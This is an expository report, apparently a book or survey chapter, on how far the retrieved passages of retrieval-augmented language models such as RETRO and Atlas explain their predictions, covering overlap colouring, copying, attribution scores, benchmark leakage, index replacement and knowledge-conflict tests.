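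RETRO's attention weights show less clearly than kNN-LM's record weights how each record affected a prediction. Even the smallest RETRO model has three cross-attention layers with 16 parallel attention calculations in each, so it produces 48 sets of weights over 256 retrieved tokens for every token it predicts. A large weight shows that the network drew heavily on a retrieved token at that point, but later layers may amplify, reverse or discard that information. The encoded token also contains information from the text that the model was writing, so it doesn't represent the record alone.

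Self-attention, the operation by which each position in a text draws on earlier positions, adds another complication. Each chunk takes in information from its own records, and self-attention carries some of it forward to later chunks. Borgeaud and colleagues point out that a token can therefore depend on all the records retrieved so far. In a text of the full 2,048 tokens, with two records per chunk, the last chunk can depend on 62 records. Two of them affect it directly, and the other 60 can affect it only through the text in between.

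### The coloured samples

To support their claim that retrieval makes outputs more transparent, Borgeaud and colleagues printed texts generated by their largest model (7.5 billion parameters). They coloured each token by the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that also appears in the records retrieved for the previous chunk. Beside each text, they printed one the same model generated with retrieval switched off.

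One prompt begins "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers." Without retrieval, the model soon moves on to frogs, Golden Retrievers, kangaroos and meerkats. With retrieval, it keeps to beavers and their teeth, tails and lodges, and its text shares phrases with the retrieved pages. Those pages plausibly kept the model on the subject, but the comparison has only one sample with retrieval and one without.

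The details are harder to trace. The model writes that beavers use their teeth "to gnaw at rocks and cut trees". One of the retrieved pages describes beavers picking up "rocks and sticks" and gnawing at trees. Both "gnaw at" and "rocks and" therefore count as overlaps, although neither record describes beavers gnawing rocks. The colours mark words that occur in the records, but they don't show that the model combined those words incorrectly.

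In the next sentence, the model writes that beavers steer with their flat tails. Neither of the records it could consult directly at that point mentions steering, but a record from one chunk earlier does, and compares the tail to a rudder. Self-attention may have carried the fact forward, or it may have come from the model's weights. The colouring doesn't show which happened, because it compares each chunk only with the latest records.

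The display works much better for the *Hamlet* example. Given the opening of the play, the model without retrieval invents a dialogue that ends with Francisco repeating "Approach me not". With retrieval, it continues with Shakespeare's text. For one chunk, a reader can even tell which retrieved record was responsible. One of the two latest records breaks off after "sick at heart" and continues into the prologue of *Romeo and Juliet*, while the other contains the lines that RETRO wrote next. This is strong evidence that the second record supplied the words, because the lines are long and distinctive, the model failed to produce them without retrieval, and the other record doesn't contain them.

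For texts that people had written, Borgeaud and colleagues used a more informative colouring, based on the difference between the model's loss on each token with and without retrieval. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a much lower loss with retrieval means that retrieval made the token much easier to predict. This tests whether the prediction of each token depends counterfactually on all the retrieved records together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single record.

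One of these texts is a 2021 Wikipedia article about the Tokyo Paralympics, which says that organisers had originally scheduled the event from 25 August to 6 September 2020. Retrieval made those dates much easier to predict, and both retrieved passages contain them. One passage, written before the postponement, is closer to the article in wording, since it gives the dates of the coming event in the same "from … to" form. The other is closer in meaning, since it gives them as the original dates of an event that had since moved to 2021. The loss difference does not show how much each passage contributed to the prediction.

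An article about the 2021 final of the All-Ireland Senior Football Championship shows a different limit. Retrieval made it easier for the model to predict that Tyrone, one of the county teams, had played in the final. The retrieved record that mentions Tyrone is about the 2018 final, which Tyrone lost to Dublin. That record evidently helped the model predict the name, but it is not evidence of who played in 2021, so a reader checking the prediction would rightly reject it as support.

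### With retrieval switched off

Turning retrieval off also shows how much RETRO can do from its weights alone. Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO without retrieval to an ordinary model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data. On C4, the two had the same score to two decimal places at all four sizes. The largest models both scored 0.78 bits per byte, and retrieval improved RETRO's score to 0.66. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model was right 69 per cent of the time, RETRO without retrieval 70 per cent and RETRO with retrieval 73 per cent.

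These results matter for completeness because training with an external memory did not make RETRO dependent on it, at least judging by average scores. Using only its weights, RETRO still predicts about as well as an ordinary model, and the retrieved records account for the further improvement.

Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to models that had already been trained without it. They froze the original weights and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention layers, using 3 per cent as many sequences as the original training. With retrieval off, such a model performs exactly as it did before the conversion, because its weights still contain everything it had learned. The retrieval record doesn't show any of that knowledge.

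The averages also do not show that each retrieved passage matters. The largest model scored 0.67 on C4 with one passage per chunk and 0.66 with ten, so a single passage provides most of the benefit. One reason may be that several of the retrieved passages in the printed examples are near-copies of one another.

On questions from search-engine users, an ordinary model of similar size answered 30.4 per cent correctly without any documents. RETRO answered 45.5 per cent correctly after further training with 20 Wikipedia passages per question. A rival system that also read retrieved passages reached 51.4 per cent. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the rival did better because it relied more on its encoder, the part that reads the retrieved passages, and they suggested looking for ways to force RETRO to do the same.

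### Copying or generalising

A model that can search its training data may do well on a test because its memory contains the test text or something very like it. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but some overlap remained. In one example, RETRO could copy most of two chunks about the actor Daniel Radcliffe from web pages that repeat his Wikipedia biography.

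Borgeaud and colleagues therefore measured how much of the improvement came from such leakage. For each test chunk, they retrieved the ten closest passages in the training data and found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They recalculated the scores using only chunks whose overlap was within a given limit. RETRO benefited from overlap more than the ordinary model did, as expected of a model that can copy. But it still outperformed the ordinary model at the strictest limit, where a 64-token chunk could share at most 8 consecutive tokens with any retrieved passage. They took this as a sign that RETRO can generalise by combining its weights with the retrieved text, and concluded that leakage explains only a modest fraction of the gains.

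They also tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily edited in September 2021, after they had collected their data. The largest model improved from 0.65 to 0.61 bits per byte, or 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent on C4. Leakage can't explain an improvement on new articles, but as the Tyrone example shows, a new article can still share names, dates and stock phrases with old ones.

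Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, questioned whether RETRO's improvement came from generalisation. A chunk that passes the 8-token limit can still contain many shorter overlaps, and these might account for the whole improvement. To test this, they built a 425-million-parameter version of RETRO with a memory of 52 billion tokens from openly available sources. Like the original, it used 64-token chunks and two neighbours. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11 per cent overall, with reductions ranging from 3 per cent for Wikipedia to 42 per cent for GitHub code.

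They then sorted individual tokens by overlap. Suppose a retrieved passage contains "beavers live near rivers" and the new text reads "otters live near rivers". If each word is one token, "rivers" has an overlap of three because "live near rivers" occurs in the passage. The overlap is two for "near", one for "live" and zero for "otters".

The loss fell steeply as the overlap grew. At five overlapping tokens, it was 6 per cent of the loss for tokens with no overlap. Common phrases recur in many documents and are easy for any language model to predict, so this figure alone doesn't prove that RETRO was copying. Norlund and colleagues therefore compared the loss for each token with retrieval on and off. On balance, retrieval improved predictions at every level of overlap from one token up, and from three tokens up it almost never made a prediction worse. Where nothing overlapped, it made predictions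 slightly worse on balance, though it improved some. They concluded that the gains come "almost exclusively" from tokens that overlap.

A reader can trace some of RETRO's predictions but not others. When RETRO copies a distinctive phrase, the reader can find the phrase in a record, see that it continues in the same way, and switch retrieval off to check whether the record affected the prediction. The names, figures and quotations that people most want to trace are often copied like this. When nothing overlaps, as when the model draws a conclusion in its own words, the records still make individual tokens more or less likely, but the reader has no visible link to follow, and retrieval doesn't improve these predictions on average.

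Overlap includes more than copying, though. In the article about the football final, "Tyrone" counts as an overlapping token because it occurs in a record, but the sentences around it are different. Picking the right name out of a differently worded passage takes more than repeating a phrase, and could reasonably be called generalisation. "The" can have the same overlap of one by chance. The sorting shows that retrieval helps with words that appear in the records, but not how the model chose among them.

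The replication by Norlund and colleagues also used a memory only about 2.5 per cent as large as the original one. They lacked the resources to train a separate model without retrieval, so they compared RETRO with retrieval switched on and off. They argued that this should not affect their conclusion, because Borgeaud and colleagues had found a constant gain across model sizes and almost identical scores for the ordinary model and RETRO without retrieval. The smaller memory is a more serious concern. In the original experiments on C4, the model of 425 million parameters improved from 0.92 to 0.90 with a memory of 36 billion tokens and to 0.77 with the full one. Most of the benefit therefore appeared only with memories far larger than the one in the replication. A larger memory is more likely to contain a near-copy of any given text, which would favour the copying explanation, but it is also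 more likely to contain a relevant passage in different words.

### What makes a record useful

The same group then asked whether RETRO's retriever uses the right kind of similarity. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) measured how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk. They compared this improvement with how close the embeddings of the chunk and its records were, and with how many tokens the chunk and its records shared.

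| Measure of similarity | Rank correlation with improvement (Spearman) | Linear correlation with improvement (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of embeddings | 0.328 | 0.134 |
| Shared tokens | 0.494 | 0.415 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure predicts the improvement perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no such relation. Shared tokens did clearly better on both correlations. But their linear correlation of 0.415 accounts for only about 17 per cent (0.415 squared) of the variation in improvement between chunks. Counting shared tokens is a crude measure of what a model could copy, because it ignores their order and treats a rare name like any common word.

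In a follow-up, Doostmohammadi and colleagues replaced the embedding retriever with BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They did not retrain the model. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with the embedding retriever and 8.95 with BM25. The two methods found largely different passages. Only 17.6 per cent of the four best BM25 results were among the 100 best by embedding.

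BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, so anyone can see why a passage ranked high. In this experiment, the retriever that is easier to explain was also more useful. The result may not carry over to other tasks, since Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted existing text. They did not test question answering, where the relevant passage may use different words from the question.

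Overlap also affects whether RETRO learns to use its records. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added RETRO's layers to a GPT model with 345 million parameters. They trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a record could share with the 64-token chunk. When records shared fewer than 32 tokens with the chunk, the model hardly learned to use them, and its perplexity never fell below about 10. With the limit raised to 38, perplexity eventually dropped to about 5.6, roughly the same as with no limit.

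All the versions received the same kind of unfiltered records in the test. A list of retrieved passages would therefore have looked the same for a model that relied on them and for one that had learned to ignore them. Both lists would have fully recorded where the passages came from, but only a comparison of the models' predictions could show that the passages contributed more to one than to the other.

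Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then replaced part of the retrieved text in training with a paraphrase of the chunk itself. A version that had not previously used its records learned to use them. Versions that already used them learned faster, even where the paraphrases added little overlap. They concluded that shared tokens are a useful indicator of what makes a model use its records, but "clearly not the full story". The size of the model limits this result as well, and they did not train a model from scratch.

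### Retrieving training data since RETRO

Researchers still let models search the kind of text they trained on, but recent work mostly omits RETRO's special layers. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, put the retrieved passages before the question. Their memory, CompactDS, contains 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics sites and other sources, chosen to match the breadth of pretraining data. They removed paragraphs that closely resembled the test questions.

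With ten passages per question, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 48.3 to 55.1 on five sets of difficult questions, including university-level science and competition mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 68.8 to 71.2, although its scores on graduate-level science questions fell. The memory was not a copy of Llama's training data, so finding a passage in it does not prove that the model had seen the passage before.

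This arrangement gives a reader less guidance than RETRO in one respect, because every word of the answer can draw directly on all the passages, while RETRO's cross-attention links each stretch of 64 tokens directly to a few records.

The CompactDS memory is fixed and public, so an auditor can repeat a search and get the same passages. Lyu and colleagues also tried Google Search, but found that it was expensive, the same search could return different results, and many pages failed to load. Llama 3.1 8B also answered better with CompactDS, scoring 3.8 points above the 51.3 it averaged with passages from Google.

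In another experiment, they took 100 retrieved passages for each question, added each one to the question separately and measured how much it raised the model's probability for the correct answer. Then they gave the model the three most helpful passages. Averaged over three of the question sets, the score was 55.0 without retrieval, 63.0 with the best practical set-up and 71.2 with these three passages. The method can't be used in a real system because it needs the correct answer in advance, but it does measure the effect of each passage on its own. The eight-point gap between the last two scores suggests that the retriever often ranked less helpful passages above more helpful ones.

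Fang and colleagues estimated how much more training compute five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, would need to score as well without retrieval as they did when retrieving from their own training datasets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they would need about five times as much on average, but the largest model would need only 2.88 times as much. RETRO's gain from retrieval had stayed constant up to 7 billion parameters.

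The improvement on MMLU barely changed when Fang and colleagues discarded every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with a test question. This is hard to explain by copying alone, especially since few documents will state a multiple-choice question and continue with the right option. The benefit was also larger for science and mathematics than for the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may work partly as additional processing, not only as a store of facts.

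If they are right, overlap colouring is of little use for such systems. A passage on mechanics might help a model solve a physics problem without sharing any distinctive phrase with the answer, and the display would leave the answer uncoloured. The copying that Norlund and colleagues found made RETRO less impressive as a reasoner, but it also made part of its behaviour easy to check. If a model makes better use of its passages, that use may be harder to detect.

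Switching retrieval off still tests whether the passages affect an answer. Adding the passages changed the answers to 28.1 per cent of the MMLU questions, while moving to a model about twice the size changed 39.7 per cent. Fang and colleagues infer that when retrieval doesn't help, the model more often fails to use the passages than gives a wrong answer because of them.

Singh and colleagues found that their models got most of the benefit of retrieval even from documents they had trained on. The extra benefit of new documents was largest for models with little training and generally approached zero as training increased. In a well-trained model, it is therefore hard to tell from the size of the improvement whether a passage supplied a new fact or made a known one easier to use.

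## Atlas: reading the passages and replacing the index

Atlas, a question-answering system that Meta AI published in 2022, trains its retriever and its language model together. In RETRO, a frozen copy of BERT chose the passages, so training the language model could not change which ones it received. Izacard and colleagues tested the claim about interpretability more directly than earlier designers had. They read the passages behind 50 correct answers, looked for leaked exam questions, and replaced the whole external memory, which they call the index, to see whether the answers would change.

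### How Atlas reads its passages

Atlas's retriever, Contriever, uses the BERT architecture to turn the question and every passage into embeddings. It ranks each passage by the dot product of its embedding with the question's, as the original RAG retriever did. Contriever learned from unlabelled text, so nobody had to mark which passages answer which questions. The largest index held 387 million passages, about a tenth of them from Wikipedia and the rest from other web pages.

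The language model is T5, an older Google model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. Izacard and colleagues built versions with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The software puts the question in front of each retrieved passage, and the encoder processes each of these texts separately. The software then joins the results into one long table, which the decoder uses through cross-attention as it writes the answer. This technique, called Fusion-in-Decoder, saves computation because the encoder's self-attention takes computation proportional to the square of the text's length. Self-attention over twenty passages in one long text would take about 400 times as much computation as over a single passage, while processing them separately takes only 20 times as much.

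Reading the passages separately also makes it easy to remove one. The encoder's output for a page on Scottish banknotes depends only on that page and the question, so an auditor can delete the page's rows from the table and rerun the decoder with the other rows unchanged. As in RETRO, though, the final probability does not split into one term per passage.

### Scoring passages by their effect

During joint training, Izacard and colleagues hid 15 per cent of each training text, in runs of about three tokens. The retriever found 20 passages, and the language model used them to fill the gaps, learning from its errors in the usual way. The researchers then scored how much each passage had helped, and adjusted the retriever so that the retriever's own scores, rescaled to add up to one, moved closer to these target scores.

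The final version of Atlas uses perplexity distillation, which gives the language model one passage at a time and notes the probability of the correct answer:

target for a passage = P(answer | question, this passage) / Σ P(answer | question, each passage)

Leave-one-out distillation, an alternative that Izacard and colleagues tested, gives the language model all the passages except one. The further the probability of the correct answer falls, the higher the missing passage scores:

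target for a passage = [1 / P(answer | question, all passages but this one)] / Σ [1 / P(answer | question, all passages but each one in turn)]

Suppose the retriever returns the banknote page, a guide to Edinburgh that mentions the pound, and a page on Edinburgh Castle that does not mention money. The language model gives "pound" a probability of 0.9 if its input includes either of the first two pages, and 0.3 otherwise.

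| Passage | Probability with this passage alone | Perplexity distillation target | Probability without this passage | Leave-one-out target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote page | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Edinburgh guide | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Castle page | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Leave-one-out scores the castle page as high as the banknote page, because removing any single page changes nothing. Perplexity distillation ranks the pages correctly, but it gives the castle page a share of 0.14, even though the model reaches 0.3 from its weights alone and the page adds nothing to that. Shapley values would give the castle page 0 and the other two pages 0.3 each. Both targets are used to rank passages for training, and neither measures how much a passage contributed.

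Both calculations also need the correct answer, which is available only in training. When a user asks a question, the retriever compares embeddings and in effect predicts which passages would help. Atlas's retriever favours the kinds of passages that raised the probability of correct answers in training, which explains its selections in general but not why a particular page ranked first.

Izacard and colleagues tested two further methods. One, EMDR², trains the retriever to raise a weighted sum like the one in the original RAG design, and the other uses attention. After fine-tuning on 64 examples of each of three tasks, the four methods had average scores between 43.0 and 45.7, compared with 42.2 for a retriever that stayed fixed during joint training. With 1,024 examples, the differences almost disappeared. Izacard and colleagues found that no method was systematically better, and chose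 perplexity distillation because it was more stable than two of the others and needed less computation than leave-one-out. The methods could have similar averages and still disagree about which passage helped with a particular question.

The Atlas paper concludes that joint training mainly benefits the language model, which learns to use and combine the retrieved passages. After training on 64 examples, a T5 model without retrieval answered 6.5 per cent of Natural Questions correctly, while the version with retrieval and perplexity distillation answered 45.0 per cent.

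### Attention as a measure of contribution

Attention distillation takes its target from attention scores that the decoder already computes. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, introduced it as a substitute for human labels. Treating every passage that contains the answer as helpful would be simpler, but they gave an example where this fails. The sentence "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 in London" contains the right answer to the question of where she was born but does not support it.

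Izacard and Grave instead scored each passage by averaging the decoder's attention scores over all the passage's tokens and over all layers and heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). They assumed that passages with higher scores were more useful, and a test supported this. Their system answered 48.2 per cent of the questions correctly with 100 retrieved passages, 42.9 per cent with only the retriever's top ten, and 46.8 per cent with the ten that had received the most attention.

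In the Atlas paper, Izacard and colleagues added the correction that a token's contribution "cannot be evaluated from the attention score" alone, because the length of its value vector matters too. Attention multiplies each token's value vector, a list of numbers, by the token's attention weight and adds up the results. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had found this effect in BERT. The model gives large attention weights to the markers that separate passages, but their vectors are so short that they contribute little.

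Multiplying the weight by the vector's length gives a better but still incomplete measure of contribution. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other out, and later layers can still discard the result, as in RETRO.

Researchers were already debating whether attention explains predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions. If so, a model's actual attention weights are not the only possible account of its output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and showed that the alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that attention predicts how important inputs are to a model's output, but only noisily.

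A more practical test is whether attention predicts the effect of deleting part of the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a plain average over heads does this poorly for some models. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head by making 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples. With these coefficients, attention predicted the effects of new deletions about as well as methods that need many deletions for every answer. Attention weights therefore carry information about contribution, but the researchers needed deletion experiments to find out which heads to trust.

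There is direct evidence that attention is only part of the mechanism in Atlas itself. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* traced how an answer gets from a passage to the output by running the model on an original and an altered passage, then inserting intermediate results from one run into the other to see which of them changed the answer. When Atlas copied from the passage, the feed-forward calculations in the middle layers mattered more than attention.

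### Fifty sets of passages

To find out what Atlas retrieves, Izacard and colleagues studied its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version on 285 of these questions and gave it 30 passages per question. It answered 56.4 per cent correctly, compared with 43.5 per cent for a T5 of the same size without retrieval.

They then read the passages for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 44 per cent of the questions, the passages contained some useful background, such as the context of a quotation or figures that narrowed down the options. For 26 per cent, a passage contained everything needed to answer the question. For one question (2 per cent), a passage contained the question word for word, together with its answer. For the remaining 28 per cent, they found nothing that would obviously make the question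 easier.

For those 14 questions, a user could read every passage and still not learn why Atlas chose the right option. The answer may have come from the weights or from a lucky guess among four options, or the passages may have helped in a way that human readers do not recognise. With only 50 questions, the true share of such questions could plausibly lie between about 17 and 42 per cent. Even 17 per cent would be a problem for the claim that retrieved passages explain predictions.

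The other 72 per cent are weaker evidence for the claim than they may seem. Izacard and colleagues judged whether a passage would help a non-expert, which does not show that it helped the model. The T5 without retrieval got 43.5 per cent of the questions right, so Atlas could probably have answered many of the 50 sampled questions without passages. The sample also left out wrong answers, which an auditor would most want to explain.

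Izacard and colleagues also counted how often the text of the correct option appeared in the passages. Accuracy was 55 per cent when it did not appear and 77 per cent when it appeared more than 15 times. We would expect this rise if Atlas found its answers in the passages, but it could also occur if Atlas ignored them. A term such as "photosynthesis" occurs on many web pages, so it is more likely to turn up in the retrieved passages, and T5 is also more likely to have learned about it in training. To separate the two explanations, someone could run the same questions without passages and check whether accuracy is still higher on those whose correct option had appeared more often.

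The count also covered only the correct option. Atlas's input lists all four options, so the retriever may have found passages that mention the wrong ones just as often. If it did, the model could not have identified the correct option from the number of mentions alone.

For about 70 per cent of the questions, none of the top 25 passages contained the text of the correct option. If Atlas answered 55 per cent of these correctly, they account for about 38.5 percentage points of its 56.4 per cent accuracy, or roughly two thirds of its correct answers. Izacard and colleagues caution that a passage can be useful without containing the exact wording of an option.

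Larger models show the same pattern. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to judge whether retrieved text contained enough information to answer a question. It agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test cases. When the text was insufficient, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35 to 62 per cent of cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases, the model combined part of the answer from the text with part from its weights. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from its weights.

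Today's search agents, which run many searches before they answer, also rely heavily on information stored in their weights. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. Without a search tool, one model answered 44.5 per cent of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models could search, more than half of their queries built on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. A log of such a search shows which documents the agent consulted, but the agent may have consulted them to confirm a guess from its weights.

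### Exam questions in the index

The index was more useful for checking whether the test was fair. MMLU's questions come from real exams, and some are on the web with their answers. A model with access to them can score well by copying the answers. Izacard and colleagues searched the retrieved passages for long runs of words shared with a question, and checked by hand every case where the run covered at least three quarters of the question. They estimated that 2.8 per cent of the questions had leaked into the index. When they removed the suspicious passages and ran the language model again, the score fell from 56.4 to 55.8 per cent.

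Finding leaked questions is laborious for a model without retrieval. Researchers would need access to its training text, which at the time ran to as many as 1.4 trillion tokens, about 35 times the size of Atlas's web collection. Removing a leaked question's effect from the weights would be barely feasible.

Leaked questions may still affect the filtered score, so Izacard and colleagues go too far in describing it as an estimate of pure, non-leaked performance. T5 was trained on a large collection of web pages before it became part of Atlas, and those pages may have included some of the same exam questions. Filtering the index stops Atlas from looking them up, but it doesn't remove anything T5 memorised. The search for shared runs of words can also miss a leaked question that is worded differently.

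The problem is larger for agents that search the live web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on medical questions, including 544 from MMLU. For 42 of these, or 7.7 per cent, the agent opened a page that revealed the answer. It did the same for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions. The researchers estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4 per cent.

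Wang and colleagues chose this agent partly because it shows its queries, the pages it visits and its reasoning. Their audit would have been much harder with an agent that shows only its answer. But they measured the effect of leaks by comparing questions with and without them, which assumes the two groups are equally difficult. Izacard and colleagues did not need this assumption because they had a fixed index and could rerun the same questions without the leaked passages.

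Finding a leaked answer among the retrieved pages does not prove that the agent used it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a stricter test, which gives an agent either the correct value or a matched incorrect one and checks whether the score is higher with the correct value.

### Replacing the index

Lewis and colleagues showed in 2020 that their system's answers changed when they replaced one edition of Wikipedia with another. Izacard and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger design that included a model without retrieval and replacements in both directions. They selected questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which team the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). They used 248 questions for fine-tuning and 806 for the test.

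The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Atlas on the 2017 answers with a 2017 Wikipedia as its index, and another on the 2020 answers with a 2020 Wikipedia. Then they tested each copy with both indexes. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Atlas gave each year's correct answer.

| Answers used in fine-tuning | Index used in the test | Gave the 2017 answer | Gave the 2020 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
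| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |

The first two rows use the same weights and questions and differ only in the index, so the new index must have caused the change. The T5 without retrieval has no index to replace, so only further training could have changed its results. After fine-tuning on the 2017 answers, it gave 12.1 per cent of the 2017 answers and 2.9 per cent of the 2020 answers. When fine-tuned on the 2020 answers, it still gave only 3.6 per cent of them, probably because its original training text was older.

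With the 2020 index, the first copy still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2 per cent of the questions. Most of these outdated answers seem to come from its training, because the second copy searched the same index and gave the 2017 answer to only 3.5 per cent of the same questions. The first copy may have memorised old facts, or its retriever may have learned to select passages about earlier years. The documents may explain some of the rest, since a Wikipedia article from 2020 can still mention a player's former club. A user who saw only the 2020 passages could not tell whether an outdated answer came from the documents or from training.

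The number of 2020 answers rose from 12 to 428 when the index changed, so Atlas must have changed its answer to at least 416 of the 806 questions. The totals don't show which ones, so identifying them would require comparing the two answers to each question.

Even that comparison would not identify the passage responsible. If Atlas changes its answer from Arsenal to Everton, the cause might be the new version of Walcott's biography, a list of Everton's players or a match report. Replacing the index changed all of them at once and may also have changed which passages the retriever found. The comparison shows that the answer depends on the index as a whole, but an editor who wants to correct one answer needs to know which passage to edit.

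Fine-tuning probably made Atlas follow the index more closely. The correct answers in the 248 training questions matched the edition of Wikipedia it was searching, so copying from the passages was a good strategy. T5 also had few of the answers stored in its weights, so there was little to override the passages. Izacard and colleagues conclude that Atlas "can be faithful" to its index, and the experiment supports that wording. It does not show how Atlas would behave without such training, or when its weights strongly encode a conflicting answer. Later tests on other models examined that conflict directly.

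A newer index can also lower a test score. When Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on the full Natural Questions collection, it scored 64.0 per cent with an index of Wikipedia from December 2018 and 59.6 per cent with one from December 2021. The questions date from around 2018. For example, the expected answer to when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022. An auditor who reruns such a question with a later index may get a different answer that is also correct.

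### Changing one passage

Testing whether an answer depends on a particular passage requires editing that passage and running the model again. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* reports this test on a version of Atlas fine-tuned on Natural Questions. The model had to name the capital of Sweden, with one sentence supplied as the retrieved passage.

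| What the sentence stated | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan has been well known in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |

Replacing Stockholm with Milan in the first sentence changes the answer, so here the prediction clearly depends on the passage. When the passage is about Italy, Atlas answers Stockholm again, and since Stockholm is not in the passage, that answer must come from its weights. The sentence in the last row does not state that Milan is a capital, yet with it Atlas gives Milan its highest probability. This row is the biggest problem for explaining answers by reading passages, because a careful reader would dismiss the sentence as irrelevant even though it caused the error.

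The researchers repeated the replacement with many facts and found that Atlas usually gives the answer in the passage. They tested only facts that Atlas could already recall correctly without a passage, so when it copied a false answer, it did so despite having the true one in its weights. Further tests showed that words for the subject, such as "Sweden", and the relation, such as "capital", both affect whether Atlas treats a passage as relevant.

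These tests used one short passage at a time. Atlas ordinarily reads 20 to 40, and several may state the same fact, so editing one may change nothing. Removing passages can also mislead, because the retriever replaces them with others. In another experiment from *LiveBrowseComp*, six models answered an average of 26.1 per cent of the questions without a search tool, but only 6.2 per cent when they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents. Reading irrelevant documents made the models fail on some questions they could otherwise answer. If an answer changes after an editor deletes a passage, the replacement may therefore be the cause. An auditor can check this by running the model again without either passage.

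## When retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

Atlas answered Milan when it was given a sentence that named Milan as Sweden's capital, although it could answer Stockholm without any passage. Researchers call this disagreement between a passage and the weights a knowledge conflict, and they create such conflicts deliberately to find out which source a model uses. The test bears directly on completeness, because an answer that matches the altered passage almost certainly comes from the passage, and the original answer almost certainly comes from the weights.

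### Altering the answer

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a systematic test. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date or number of the same kind, and asked again. For example, one question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the original passage mentioned the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. When the passage was changed to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, the model still answered Germany.

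To measure how often models revert to parametric knowledge in this way, they defined the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 altered questions and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so it is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29 per cent.

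Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, the model family behind Atlas, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They then replaced the answer in each test passage with a different one, and counted how often the model gave the original answer as a share of the times it gave either the original or the replacement. The share was 27.1 per cent on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training questions, and 1.5 per cent on questions with new answers. The low figure doesn't prove that the passages overrode what the model had learned, because the researchers had not checked whether it could answer those questions without them, and a model can't revert to an answer it never learned. A version fine-tuned on questions about news articles gave the original answer to up to 75 per cent of the questions with altered passages.

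The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and these also matter for transparency. One passage was altered to say that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and classed 19 as inventions of this kind. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the passages were changed, so the passages affected its answers, but a reader would not find the invented answers in them.

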